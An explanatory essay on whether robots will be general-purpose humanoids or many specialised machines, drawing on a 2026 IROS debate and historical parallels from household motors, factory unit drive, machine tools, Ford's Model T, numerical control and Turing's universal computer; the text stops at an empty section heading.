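# One General-Purpose Robot or Many Specialised Ones, and What the Answer Means for AI

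## One general robot or many specialised ones: the two positions

A general-purpose robot is one machine that can do many different tasks, with new software for each and few or no changes to its body. A specialised robot has a body designed for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. Most robots at work today are specialised, such as arms that weld car frames, carts that carry shelves through warehouses, and discs that vacuum floors. Over the past five years or so, dozens of start-ups have raised billions of dollars to build general-purpose robots shaped like people. Some people who design, study and finance robots expect general-purpose machines to take over most physical work, while others expect a growing variety of bodies, each fitted to its job, with shared parts and software inside.

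The two camps debated whether robots should be generalists or specialists at the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS) in Pittsburgh in autumn 2026. *What's coming up at #IROS2026?* (Smith, 2026) listed the plenary panel for 30 September. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley and Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University moderated. According to *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (Mason, 2026), they defined a generalist as a robot that can do everything a human can do, and a specialist as one that performs specific tasks reliably and fast. Matthew Mason himself argued for specialists, alongside Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda and Yu Sun. Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists.

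One of those definitions is about range and the other about quality, so a robot that does two hundred household jobs slowly and occasionally drops a plate fits neither. Neither specifies a shape, although nearly everyone in the argument pictures the generalist as a humanoid, with a torso, two arms and a roughly human layout, on legs or wheels. The comparison is also uneven, because specialists already work in factories and warehouses, as Mason points out, while generalists do not exist yet.

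### Bodies, joints and controllers

Roboticists use *embodiment* to mean the features of a robot's body that affect how it is controlled, including its limbs, joints, hands, sensors, size and weight. Two otherwise identical arms count as different embodiments if one has its camera on the wrist and the other has it on a post. The *end effector* is the tool at the end of an arm, such as a gripper, a suction cup or a hand with fingers.

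A robot's *degrees of freedom* are the independent ways it can move, and their number is roughly its number of powered joints. A cup in mid-air can move in six ways, along three axes and around three. An arm therefore needs at least six joints to put its gripper at any position and angle within reach. A seventh lets the elbow swing aside while the hand stays still. Human arms have seven degrees of freedom.

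A *policy* is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Engineers often train one on examples from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and joint movements at each instant. The policy learns to produce the movement that the person made in a similar scene.

Extra degrees of freedom make planning and control harder, as Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin explained in a roundtable that AIhub (2026) published in November. Moving a block is a problem of positions, so for a seven-joint arm on a stable wheeled base, the planner searches seven dimensions. A walking robot can fall over, so its controller must also handle velocities, accelerations and forces. A humanoid with thirty joints has thirty-six coordinates, because its whole body can also shift and tilt in six ways that no motor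 drives directly, and a velocity for each brings the total to seventy-two dimensions. If a planner tried ten settings along every dimension, it would face ten million combinations for the arm and 10⁷² for the humanoid. Real planners search more efficiently than that, but the difference is why Biswas would use a wheeled robot for a simple moving job.

Machine learning has made walking less of a problem for humanoid robots. Most modern humanoids walk using learned controllers, which engineers train in simulation and then transfer to the real robot. Biswas counts this among the causes of a sudden improvement at RoboCup, the annual robot football tournament, where humanoids now fall less and play without people following them around.

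### The case for one body

Brett Adcock, who founded the humanoid maker Figure in 2022, argues in TIME's *Brett Adcock* that "the world was built for humans", so a robot that deals with it as people do could "automate a huge range of tasks". The Free Press Journal describes a test of success for such a robot, in which someone asks it aloud to have the laundry done before they get home, and it plans and works unaided for hours in an unfamiliar house.

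RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, makes a longer argument in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots?* (2026). It begins by granting that a wheeled cart moves boxes more efficiently than legs do, and that a fixed arm welds car frames better than any human-shaped machine could. It then gives four reasons for the humanoid form, none of which concern mechanical efficiency.

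One argument for a general-purpose humanoid robot is that doorways, staircases, vehicles, tools and control panels are already designed for people, so it can start work in an existing building without alterations. A specialised robot usually needs somebody to adapt its surroundings, which is slow and expensive. Engineers call this "integration", and it covers the tools, fixtures, safety equipment and programming that fit a robot to a workplace.

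This is a good argument for human reach and human-like hands, but a much weaker one for legs. Factories already move goods on carts and forklifts, so their floors suit wheels as well as feet. RethinkX concedes this for a flat, single-storey warehouse. Brian Heater (2025), in *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*, reports that many newer humanoid companies have followed the American firm Apptronik in making the robot's lower half interchangeable. He writes that wheels are faster and more reliable for now, and that a robot on wheels generally stays upright when the power goes off.

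A humanoid that could take a person's place would be valuable, but Biswas objects more bluntly that the argument assumes humanoids work, which Biswas said in November 2026 was "absolutely not the case". Biswas is also a trustee of RoboCup, which will hold only humanoid football from 2028 because its trustees think it is scientifically worthwhile to integrate everything in one robot form. These positions are compatible, because a humanoid can be worth researching without being worth buying.

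RethinkX's next reason is the availability of training data. Learned policies need enormous numbers of examples, and a robot shaped like a person can learn from video of people at work, teleoperation and workers in sensor suits. A robot with a less human shape could use much less of this data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks (2025), a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, predicts that such training will not make today's humanoids dexterous, even if investors and technology companies spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on it. If he is right, a human shape is far less useful than RethinkX supposes, because a great many of the jobs still left to humans require dexterous fingers.

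People specialise because a new occupation takes them months or years to learn. RethinkX also argues that a robot needs only a software update to go from a factory one day to a kitchen the next, so a body that can do almost anything is worth far more in a robot than in a person. In manufacturing terms, RethinkX is claiming that changeover cost, the time and money lost when a machine switches between tasks, falls close to zero.

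An example with invented prices shows where that would matter. Suppose a site has ten jobs that each take an hour a day, and a specialised machine for each costs $5,000. The ten machines cost $50,000, and each is idle for twenty-three hours a day. A general robot that works at half their speed finishes all ten jobs in twenty hours, so on equipment cost alone it is worth buying at any price below $50,000. Now suppose a single job takes a specialised machine twenty hours a day. The general robot would need forty hours, so the owner would have to buy two, and they would be cheaper than the $5,000 specialist only if each cost less than $2,500. Quick retraining is therefore worth most where jobs are short and varied, as in a home, and very little on a welding line. It also changes only the software, so a robot moved from a factory to a kitchen still has the same fingers, weight and strength.

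The remaining reason is familiarity. People find a human-shaped helper more intuitive and less unsettling than one shaped like a crab or one with many arms. Designers can also draw on their own experience of having a human body. RethinkX adds that other familiar shapes will soon follow, a dog for security and a horse or mule for hauling, so it expects three or four body shapes, including the human one.

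RethinkX expects general-purpose humanoids to dominate for "at least the next decade", while AI is immature and short of data. Once robots are plentiful and AI is better, it says, specialised robots without the human form may make sense again for many uses.

### The case for many bodies

In three minutes at IROS, Mason described a universe of all tasks, where a task is anything somebody might ask a robot to do and each robot covers a region. A welding or order-picking robot covers a small region, and a true generalist would cover one as large as a human's. Animals have regions too. The octopus's and the human's partly overlap, while the ant's, Mason suggests, does not overlap ours at all unless one ignores scale. Saying that all robots should be generalists amounts to removing every small region and keeping the large one. Mason asks whether anybody would do the same to animals, and concludes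 that some robots should be generalists, but not all.

The analogy with animals is weaker than Mason's kitchen example. Unlike animal species, robots can copy skills from one another and share production lines that lower their price, so some of the pressure that keeps species distinct does not apply to them. In the kitchen, the person is the generalist, and the dishwasher, rice cooker and blender are the specialists. Washing dishes is well inside the human region of the map, but people still buy dishwashers because of the time, cost and tedium of washing by hand, which the map leaves out. A general robot that could wash dishes would face the same comparison, and might well end up loading the dishwasher instead.

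Lacking a body part can also be an advantage. In the AIhub discussion, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen brought up Douglas Bader, a Royal Air Force pilot who had lost both legs in an accident. According to Slavkovik, this helped him cope better with high acceleration.

Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol argued at the same roundtable that many robots of different shapes, each built for its task, could together match what a human can do, "through multiplication rather than putting everything in one agent". On Mason's map, this amounts to covering the human region with small patches. The difficulty is at the edges of the patches, where one machine must hand its work to another or a job that no machine covers falls to a person. Hauert has watched conference exhibition floors fill with drones, then robot dogs, and now hands and humanoids, but still welcomes the current wave,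 partly because its hardware and control methods can transfer to other shapes.

Investors have also taken up the evolutionary argument. Lux Capital's *The Age of Embodied Intelligence* predicts that robots will have a variety of bodies shaped by task, terrain and context, and argues that robotics should follow "the logic of evolution - not the ego of its creators".

Heater, who writes for a trade association of automation companies, thinks even humanoid robots are becoming less like humans. Five-fingered hands were the first "essential" feature that makers gave up, and legs seem to be next. Rich Walker of Shadow Robotics told a London audience about a customer who had persuaded the company that a twelve-fingered hand was best for the customer's application. Years earlier, Heater had doubted that Agility's two-legged robot, Digit, counted as a humanoid, and one of Agility's founders objected.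 If "humanoid" is defined this loosely, a forecast that humanoids will win can come true even as robots become less alike.

### One body, one model, one product

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether most robots will have the same body, whether the same trained model will control them, and whether one company's product will dominate, as a few phones do.

RethinkX expects one general-purpose body to prevail for about a decade, while Mason and Hauert don't expect it to prevail at all. Neither position settles what software the robots will run. Lux Capital expects many bodies and says the next giants will be companies whose AI generalises across them. Nicolas Heess of Google DeepMind also expects varied bodies, and told the London audience that general-purpose robots would come in "all shapes and sizes". Sharing AI across bodies relies on cross-embodiment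 transfer, the use of data or skills from one robot body to control a different one. How well this works depends on the embodiment gap, the work that remains before a shared model can run on a particular robot. The reverse is also possible, with identical humanoids running quite different models in a hospital and a warehouse.

The question about products is commercial. Fortune (2023) reported that Figure wanted a robot that could be "iterated on like an iPhone", and Adcock spoke of selling millions. Elon Musk has predicted ten billion humanoids by 2040, and Heater observes that forecasts of this size depend on a whole industry settling on a single form. Even if it did, many companies could sell robots of that form, just as dozens of companies make cars, nearly all of which have four wheels and a steering wheel. A dominant humanoid could also take most sales of general-purpose robots without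 reducing sales of welding arms and dishwashers. Companies that supply only components or trained models may do well whether or not one form dominates, because the same motor, camera or model can be used in many different machines.

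## The household electric motor

Electric motors are now components inside thousands of different machines, but companies first sold them to households as one general device. In the 1910s a family could buy a single motor with a set of attachments and connect whichever one the job needed. A few decades later almost every appliance had its own motor. This is a simple case to begin with because the shared part only turned a shaft.

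### One motor and a box of attachments

Mary Pattison, president of the New Jersey State Federation of Women's Clubs, tested labour-saving machines at an "experiment station" in her home. Sunday Magazine's *Experiment Station To Solve Housekeepers' Problems* quotes a newspaper account of a visit there in March 1911. Pattison wheeled a small motor up to a coffee mill, slipped in a pin and turned a crank, and within ten seconds the mill was grinding. She then pulled out the pin and said the same motor would turn the washing machine, chop meat and polish silver. She had paid $75 for the motor and four attachments, which she called "quite a sum to put down at the start".

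*Embrace the Swarm* (Kelly, 1998) describes a five-pound Home Motor that Sears, Roebuck listed in its 1918 mail-order catalogue, with an egg beater, fan, mixer, grinder and buffer sold separately as attachments. Hamilton Beach of Racine, Wisconsin, also advertised a Home Motor that year. According to the dealer's description in Period Paper's *1918 Ad Hamilton Beach Home Motor Sewing Sharpening*, it was for sewing, whipping cream, sharpening knives, polishing silver and cooling the room. One general-purpose motor could drive several specialised attachments, much as one robot arm can carry different end effectors.

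Households could already buy a single-purpose machine with its own motor. Sears introduced its first electric portable sewing machine, the Franklin, in its spring 1918 catalogue at $38.75, according to the Sears Archives. In 1913 it had sold a portable without a motor for $6.75. The $32 gap also reflects wartime inflation and other differences between the two machines, but it suggests that adding electric drive to a single-purpose machine was expensive.

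Sears later sold motors in a range of types and sizes to suit different jobs. Its Craftsman booklet *How to Select and Install Electric Motors* (1970) suggested that readers count the motors they already used, saying the number would surprise them. Kelly makes the same point about homes in 1998, where fans, clocks, water pumps, video players and watches all had motors that their owners never thought about.

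Donald Norman, a design critic turned consultant, used this history to make an argument about computers. McClellan (1998), in *Designs on a PC-free future*, reports his view that the home computer, one big machine with many programs, was at the same stage as the household motor with attachments. In the introduction to *The Invisible Computer*, Norman (1998) blames some of the computer's complexity on cramming too many functions into one box, and recommends separate devices for separate tasks. General-purpose computers have done much better than he expected.

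Interesting Thing of the Day's *Invisible Computing* summarises Norman's explanation for the motor: early ones were large, heavy and expensive, so people bought one and shared it, and later ones were small and cheap enough to build into appliances. Weight was still a problem in 1918, when a five-pound motor was easy to carry to the kitchen table but too heavy for a hair dryer. Norman also thinks that buyers change as a technology matures. Enthusiasts put up with awkward early products, while most people wait for "value without hassle", and having to put in and take out a pin for every job is a small hassle.

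### When one shared motor is cheaper

Suppose a household has *n* tasks and a motor costs *c*. Each task needs a working part, such as a whisk or a grindstone, whether or not it has its own motor, so the cost of those parts doesn't affect the choice between one motor and several. Leaving those parts out, separate appliances cost *nc*.

A shared motor costs only *c* to buy, but somebody has to move it from task to task. Let *u* be the number of changeovers over the motor's life, *t* the time each takes, and *w* the value of a unit of that time. Changeovers then cost *wtu*. The shared machine may also do some tasks less well than a dedicated one would, and *p* is the total cost of that penalty. Sharing is cheaper when *c* + *wtu* + *p* is less than *nc*, or

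(*n* − 1)*c* > *wtu* + *p*.

The left side is the money saved on motors, and the right side is what the owner gives up to save it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household has five tasks, makes 500 changeovers of three minutes each, and values its time at $0.20 a minute. The changeovers then cost $300. Assume also that the shared machine does every task perfectly, so *p* is zero. If a motor costs $100, sharing one saves four motors, or $400, and comes out $100 ahead. If a motor costs $20, sharing saves only $80 and comes out $220 behind. The only difference between the two cases is the price of the motor, the general machine's most expensive part. Sharing breaks even when a motor costs $75.

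The household can also mix the two. Suppose that 300 of the 500 changeovers are for sewing. Giving the sewing machine its own motor removes $180 of changeovers, and leaves $120 for the other four tasks. These are the total costs, leaving out the working parts:

| | Motor costs $100 | Motor costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| One motor shared by all five tasks | $400 | $320 |
| A motor for sewing, another shared by the other four | $320 | $160 |
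| Five separate motors | $500 | $100 |

When motors are expensive, the cheapest arrangement is a specialised machine for the frequent task and a general one for the rest. This fits what Sears sold in 1918, which included both an electric sewing machine and a Home Motor, although sales of electric sewing machines could have had other causes. As motors get cheaper, it becomes worthwhile to give less frequent tasks their own motors, until no tasks are left for the shared one.

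The result depends heavily on *t* and *w*, and the historical evidence for both is poor. If a changeover took Pattison ten seconds, 500 of them would take 83 minutes and cost about $17 at the example's rate, so sharing would still be cheaper than buying a separate $20 motor. Either motors became much cheaper than that relative to people's time, or the ten seconds left out most of the work. The second explanation is likely, since somebody also had to fetch the motor, wheel it into place, clean the last attachment and put everything away.

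The value of a housewife's time is even harder to set. In September 1926, General Electric told readers of *National Geographic* that a woman who did work "a little electric motor can do is working for 3c an hour" (listed by The Henry Ford museum as *General Electric Household Appliances Advertisement, circa 1926*). At that rate, all 500 of the three-minute changeovers would cost 75 cents, and no household would buy a second motor to avoid them. The company meant that her time was worth more. A family that agreed would have had a reason to buy electric appliances, and then to buy separate ones.

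The formula leaves out storage space, which favours sharing because five appliances fill more of a cupboard than one motor and five attachments. The formula also assumes that people do one task at a time. A household with a single motor cannot run the fan while the washing machine is going, and if the motor breaks, none of the attachments work.

Economies of scale affect *c*. If every household buys five motors instead of one, factories make five times as many and the price probably falls, which makes separate motors even more attractive. But a general device that sold in huge numbers could get cheaper too, and makers of humanoid robots are counting on this. The formula also treats all motors as equal, but a shared motor has to be strong enough for the heaviest task, while one built only for a fan can be tiny. Five separate motors might therefore cost much less than five times the price of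 the shared one.

Tools can still share a part when it is expensive and quick to swap. Makers of cordless tools sell one battery that fits the drill, the saw and the sander. Each tool has its own motor, but they share the battery, which costs more than the motor and clips on in a second or two.

### From shafts to a motor on every machine

Factories also went from one source of power to many, though changeover time had little to do with it. In the nineteenth century, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine in the building. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned steel or iron "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the full length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shafts. All the shafts and belts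 turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

The first electric motors in factories, in the 1880s, replaced the steam engine but drove the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Some firms then tried "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. "Unit drive" went further and gave every machine its own motor.

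Most engineers in the 1890s advised against unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, for all but the largest machines, and their arithmetic was sound. Machines in a group rarely need full power at once, so one shared motor could be sized for their average load plus a margin. Separate motors each had to meet their own machine's peak load, and often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total. This resembles the case for one general-purpose robot that works all day over ten specialised ones that stand idle. Unit drive saved energy, belts and maintenance, but usually made a plant somewhat more expensive to equip.

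Manufacturers adopted individual motors anyway, because driving machines was a small part of production costs. Devine puts it at under a tenth of the total, and probably nearer a twentieth. Once the shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where belts had been. A failed motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same machinery, floor space and workers. These firms had already switched, so their reports may be biased, but a much smaller gain would have been enough to justify the change.

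Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year, including $40,000 on materials and $5,000 on driving its machines, and that unit drive doubles the $5,000 but raises output by a fifth. Materials rise to $48,000 and total spending to $113,000, but each item costs about 6 percent less to make. In terms of the household formula, the engineers of the 1890s had calculated (*n* − 1)*c* carefully but left out *p*, the harm that the shared engine did to the rest of the work.

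The change still took about forty years. Motors of all kinds supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929, and unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. One reason for the delay was that toolmakers still built machines for belts and pulleys. The engineer F. B. Duncan complained in 1904 that machine tools needed "a complete re-design" around the motor, and a 1928 textbook still described only a trend in that direction.

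Another reason was that the old factories built around shafts still worked, and David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that owners found it unprofitable to replace them. During the 1920s companies built many new factories, often on a single storey, and designed them for unit drive. Output per unit of labour and capital in manufacturing had grown by less than one percent a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than five percent a year. In 1990 Paul David first compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with the surge. He and Wright also attribute the surge partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, sharply higher wages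 and changes in how firms managed labour.

Devine also describes machine tools becoming more specialised in the same years. A machine that did one job all day needed only a narrow range of speeds, so the cheap alternating-current motor suited it even though the motor's speed was hard to vary. He leaves open whether the cheap motor caused the specialisation or followed from it. In either case, one standard component spread through factories while the machines around it grew less alike, as people who expect many kinds of robot body would predict.

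The first electric factories give reason for caution about the argument that a humanoid can start work in an existing building without alterations. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor also required no alterations, but it often saved large plants little or nothing. The big gains came after owners rearranged the building. A humanoid at an unchanged workstation could likewise be easy to introduce but a poor long-term arrangement. The comparison is imperfect, because a robot that can walk to a new job might give managers some of the same freedom to rearrange work that unit drive did.

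## Machine tools: many products, shared production problems

Many of the machines that factories fitted with their own motors were machine tools. *The Microeconomics of Organization and Productivity Change* (Carlsson 1983) defines these as power-driven machines that cut, form or shape metal. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool to make round parts such as bolts and axles. A milling machine moves the metal past a spinning cutter to make flat faces, slots and grooves. A grinder wears away a thin layer with an abrasive wheel, and can finish steel that is too hard for ordinary cutters. American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820. By 1930 metalworking firms had about 1,050,000 of them, including 300,000 lathes and 120,000 milling machines, according to *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson 2010).

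Like robots, machine tools can be general or specialised. They also make the parts of other machines, so a better lathe for gun makers could change how people built locomotives.

### Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars

The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1963) argued in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* that makers of rifles, sewing machines, bicycles and cars faced many of the same production problems, even though their products had different uses. All four products consist largely of metal parts that have to fit together, so their makers had to cut metal fast without overheating the tool, hold sizes precisely, shape gears and reduce friction. Rosenberg used the term *technological convergence* to describe how industries that sold unrelated products came to depend on the same production skills. A toolmaker who solved a problem for a gun factory could then sell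 the solution to a sewing-machine factory.

Specialist toolmakers appeared only when there were enough customers. Until about 1840, a typical American machinery firm made many kinds of machine for buyers nearby, because machinery was expensive to transport. In 1852 the locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin still advertised "All kinds of Machinery furnished to order". British observers at the time explained that demand was often too small to keep a large works busy with one product. Rosenberg notes that as railways spread and freight costs fell, firms could sell a narrower range of machines over a much wider area.

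The turret lathe moved between industries. An ordinary lathe has to stop while the operator fits a new cutting tool, but a turret lathe holds several in a revolving block and swings each one into place. Frederick Howe invented turret lathes at the Robbins and Lawrence gun factory, according to Thomson. During the Civil War he ran the armoury at the Providence Tool Company in Rhode Island, and asked Joseph Brown of the local firm Brown & Sharpe to build some for him. Brown & Sharpe also used them to make sewing machines. Brown added a turret that revolved by itself and a device that fed in metal rod without stopping the machine. Decades later, toolmakers developed new turret lathes for bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders then used these lathes to make crankpins, which join the driving rods to the wheels.

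Howe's next request led to a more general machine. According to John Alexander of the American Precision Museum in *Machine of the Month*, the turret lathes made percussion-cap nipples, small fittings that carry the flash into a muzzle-loading gun. Each nipple needed a fine hole, and the best tool for drilling it was a twist drill, whose two spiral grooves workers filed by hand. Howe asked Brown to mechanise the filing. Brown's universal milling machine cut the grooves by slowly turning the blank drill while a table carried it past the cutter. Brown & Sharpe delivered the first one to Howe's armoury on 14 March 1862.

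Brown solved one narrow problem in gunmaking with a machine that could turn, tilt and advance a piece of metal in front of a cutter. Those movements let it do much more than make drills, and it became the most versatile machine in the shop. In a testimonial of May 1865, Howe praised it for "making machine tools of every description" and did not mention drills. In the early 1900s a writer in the trade magazine *American Machinist* said that it could, within limits, do all the work of a drilling machine, a planer and a lathe.

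Brown & Sharpe's shipments of machine tools rose from 54 a year in the 1860s to 1,861 a year in the first five years of the twentieth century. Its knowledge spread through its employees as well as its machines, and the company often complained about firms that hired its workers away. Thomson traced 106 prominent employees and found that almost 70 percent of them had left for other firms. They went to 91 companies, including makers of shoe machinery, firearms and cars. Many of the names come from a list that Brown & Sharpe drew up for a company history, so ordinary machinists probably moved less.

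Patent data also support Rosenberg's account. Between 1900 and 1921, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 22 percent of U.S. machinists, 59 percent of machine-tool workers and 44 percent of the lathe patents in Thomson's sample. If people had learned to improve lathes only by using them, those states' share of patents should have been closer to 22 percent. Building the tools and hearing from many kinds of customers apparently also taught people how to improve them. Inventive machinists may also have moved to where the toolmakers were, and the figures can't separate the two explanations.

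The industries converged only partly. Sewing-machine makers relied much more on cast iron than gun makers did, and had to improve foundry work. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding could make the hardened balls and the rings they run in accurately enough. Still, new industries often grew inside old ones. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in Hartford, Connecticut. When bicycle sales later fell, many bicycle makers turned to cars.

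Products became more varied, but many of the problems of making them stayed the same, so separate firms could specialise in those problems. Suppliers of robot parts and trained models could play the same role, depending on how much the robots' tasks have in common. A steel rod cuts the same way whether it will end up in a rifle or a bicycle, but folding a shirt and plugging in a cable may share much less.

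### Ford's single-purpose machines

Brown & Sharpe sold two types of grinder. The universal grinder handled many shapes, while customers who manufactured on a larger scale tended to use the plain one. Building the two machines took nearly the same knowledge, but the right amount of specialisation depended on how many similar parts the customer made.

Karl Marx described the specialisation of hand tools in *Capital Volume One*. Birmingham alone, he wrote, produced 500 varieties of hammer, and often several of them served different steps of a single process. A craftsman who does every step himself loses time whenever he switches tools. When an employer gives each worker a single step, that lost time disappears, and no one needs a hammer that is passable at everything. But the employer needs enough orders to keep all those workers busy.

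Henry Ford had enough orders to justify specialised machines. Most of the machine tools at his earlier Piquette Avenue plant in Detroit were general-purpose. Freethink's *How Ford built "an efficiency engine" around the Model T* describes how, after he decided to concentrate on that one car, the company bought or built dozens of machines solely for it, including one that painted wheels and another that drilled holes in engine blocks. The only one of these machines to survive from the new Highland Park plant is at The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn (The Henry Ford, 2020). It is a 21-foot milling machine that Ford received in December 1912. It cut the undersides and main bearing holders of fifteen engine blocks in one batch, and semi-skilled workers could load and unload it. Together with the moving assembly line, such machines helped reduce the time to produce a car from about 12½ man-hours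 to 1½.

If, to use invented figures, a special-purpose machine costs $20,000 more than a general one and saves ten cents on every engine block, it pays for itself after 200,000 blocks. Ford made more than 1.8 million Model Ts in 1923, its best year, and would have made that many blocks in about six weeks. A company making 10,000 cars a year would have needed twenty years. Break-even here depends on how many copies a factory makes before the design changes, whereas for the household motor it depended on how often the owner switched tasks.

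Ford hardly changed the Model T's design for nineteen years, and then had to change nearly everything. The company stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and began producing its successor, the Model A, on 20 October, according to the Hagley museum and library in Delaware. Retooling the River Rouge plant took nine months, according to the manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin (2014). TIME (1929) used figures that Ford filed in Massachusetts to calculate losses of about $42 million in 1927 and $72 million in 1928. The total of about $114 million excludes the profits Ford might have made if it could have kept producing the Model T.

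Ford's main rival was Chevrolet, the low-priced brand of General Motors. *Tin Lizzie's Last Stand*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, reports that Chevrolet passed half a million cars in 1926 and outsold Ford by more than two to one in 1927. William Knudsen, who ran Chevrolet, had learned mass production at Ford. According to the consultancy SKMurphy's summary, General Motors used more general-purpose machines and spaced them farther apart, which left room to upgrade or replace them. Chevrolet could therefore introduce a new model every year after only a few weeks of changes. The historian David Hounshell, in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984), calls this "flexible mass production" and treats Ford's approach as a dead end. General Motors also shared the cost of its tools between brands by using many Chevrolet parts in the Pontiac.

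Ford's machines were only partly to blame for this. Ford shut down production before it had a successor ready, as WardsAuto points out, so some of the idle months went on designing a car. A factory full of adaptable machines would have stood idle during those months too. The change eventually worked, and in March 1929 Ford made about 180,000 cars to Chevrolet's 140,000. Even after the losses of 1927, the company's accumulated surplus was about $655 million, much of it presumably earned with the Model T. The single-purpose machines look like an excellent investment for 1913 but a poor one for 1926, when rivals were offering buyers more style and more features.

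American carmakers got into similar trouble a generation later. In the 1940s and 1950s they filled their engine plants with *transfer machines*, rows of cutting stations that pass each engine block automatically from one operation to the next. When the companies began competing on horsepower, they found that the machines could not accommodate even minor changes to an engine (Hounshell, *Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, 2000). In the late 1950s the industry turned to "building-block automation", which made the transfer machines more flexible.

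### Numerical control

Meanwhile, aircraft makers needed a machine that could cut a few very complicated parts. In 1948 the engineer John T. Parsons saw plans for an aeroplane with wings hollowed out of thick aluminium slabs. Removing too much metal could make a wing fail, and removing too little would make the aeroplane too heavy. Parsons had already made helicopter blades by calculating points along the curve on a crude computer and feeding them to a boring machine. He persuaded the US Air Force to support the idea, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began research on it in 1949, and commercial versions appeared from 1952.

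Under *numerical control*, a program lists the positions the cutting tool should reach, and motors move the machine through them. Earlier automatic machines were controlled mechanically, and changing what they made was slow and expensive, so they suited only long runs. With numerical control, the operator switches products by loading a different program, and no longer needs many of the templates and special fixtures. By 1958 one machine could also change its own cutting tools, so it could mill, bore and drill a part without anybody moving the part to another machine. Until the early 1970s, factories mostly used numerical control for batches of fewer than fifty parts.

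The costs in this example are invented. A hand-operated machine needs $200 of fixtures for each new design, and each copy costs $10. A numerically controlled machine needs a $300 program for each new design, and each copy costs $4. A dedicated line costs $1 million to build for one design, and each copy costs $1.

| Copies made before the design changes | Hand-operated machine | Numerical control | Dedicated line |
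|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 | $340 | $1,000,010 |
| 1,000 | $10,200 | $4,300 | $1,001,000 |
| 200,000 | $2,000,200 | $800,300 | $1,200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000,200 | $4,000,300 | $2,000,000 |

If numerical control did not exist, a company that expected to make 200,000 copies would build the dedicated line. Numerical control raises the point at which the line is worth building to about 333,000 copies. The adaptable machine is then the cheaper choice for most small jobs and some fairly large ones, but at a million copies the line is still cheaper because the savings on each copy outweigh the cost of building it.

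A large total output does not by itself justify dedicated lines. Suppose a factory makes a million parts in a hundred designs, 10,000 of each. A separate line for every design would cost $101 million in all, while numerical control would cost about $4 million. If all million parts had the same design, a dedicated line would be cheaper than numerical control.

RethinkX claims that a humanoid could change jobs with a software update. Numerical control did something similar for metal cutting. The precedent is encouraging for general-purpose robots, because cheap changeovers let one machine do the work of several, although dedicated lines still made the highest-volume products. Adoption was slow, and in 1980, nearly thirty years after the first commercial versions, numerically controlled machines made up only 25 to 30 percent of machine-tool purchases in developed market economies. By then factories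 had begun linking them together with industrial robots.

Car assembly plants became more flexible as well. Detroit's companies had long dedicated plants to large volumes of one model. In the 1980s Japanese carmakers opened factories in North America that could build a variety of vehicles, as WardsAuto's *Detroit Auto Makers Confront Flexible Manufacturing as New Necessity* recounts. The Japanese companies competed in several parts of the market with fewer plants than the Detroit firms. Flexible lines also let a company switch to another model when demand changed.

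## Computers and smartphones: where general machines won

A numerically controlled machine can make many different parts, but it can only cut metal. Computers are a much stronger example of general machines replacing specialised ones, because one computer can do any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. Phones later replaced many cameras, music players and satellite navigators, which is closer to what the makers of general-purpose robots hope to do.

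### The universal machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) why one computer can do the work of many. He considered machines that jump from one definite state to another, such as a wheel with three positions that clicks round to the next one every second unless somebody stops it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. Two short tables describe this machine completely. One gives the next position for every combination of position and lever setting, and the other gives the position in which the lamp is on.

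A digital computer can imitate the wheel by storing those tables. It keeps the current position as a number, checks the lever, looks up the next position and whether the lamp should be lit, and repeats. Any machine with a finite number of states can be described by tables like these, so one computer can imitate all such machines with a suitable program for each. Turing therefore called digital computers *universal machines*. He concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computing.

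The computer must also have enough memory for the task. The Manchester computer of 1950 could store about 165,000 bits (20 kilobytes), which is far too little for a photograph from a modern phone.

Early computers were hard to switch between tasks, even when they could in theory perform any computation. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021), the ENIAC of 1946 mostly calculated artillery tables, and operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. Designers solved this by storing the instructions in the computer's memory, as almost all general-purpose processors still do, so that switching tasks meant loading another program.

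### Calculators and word processors

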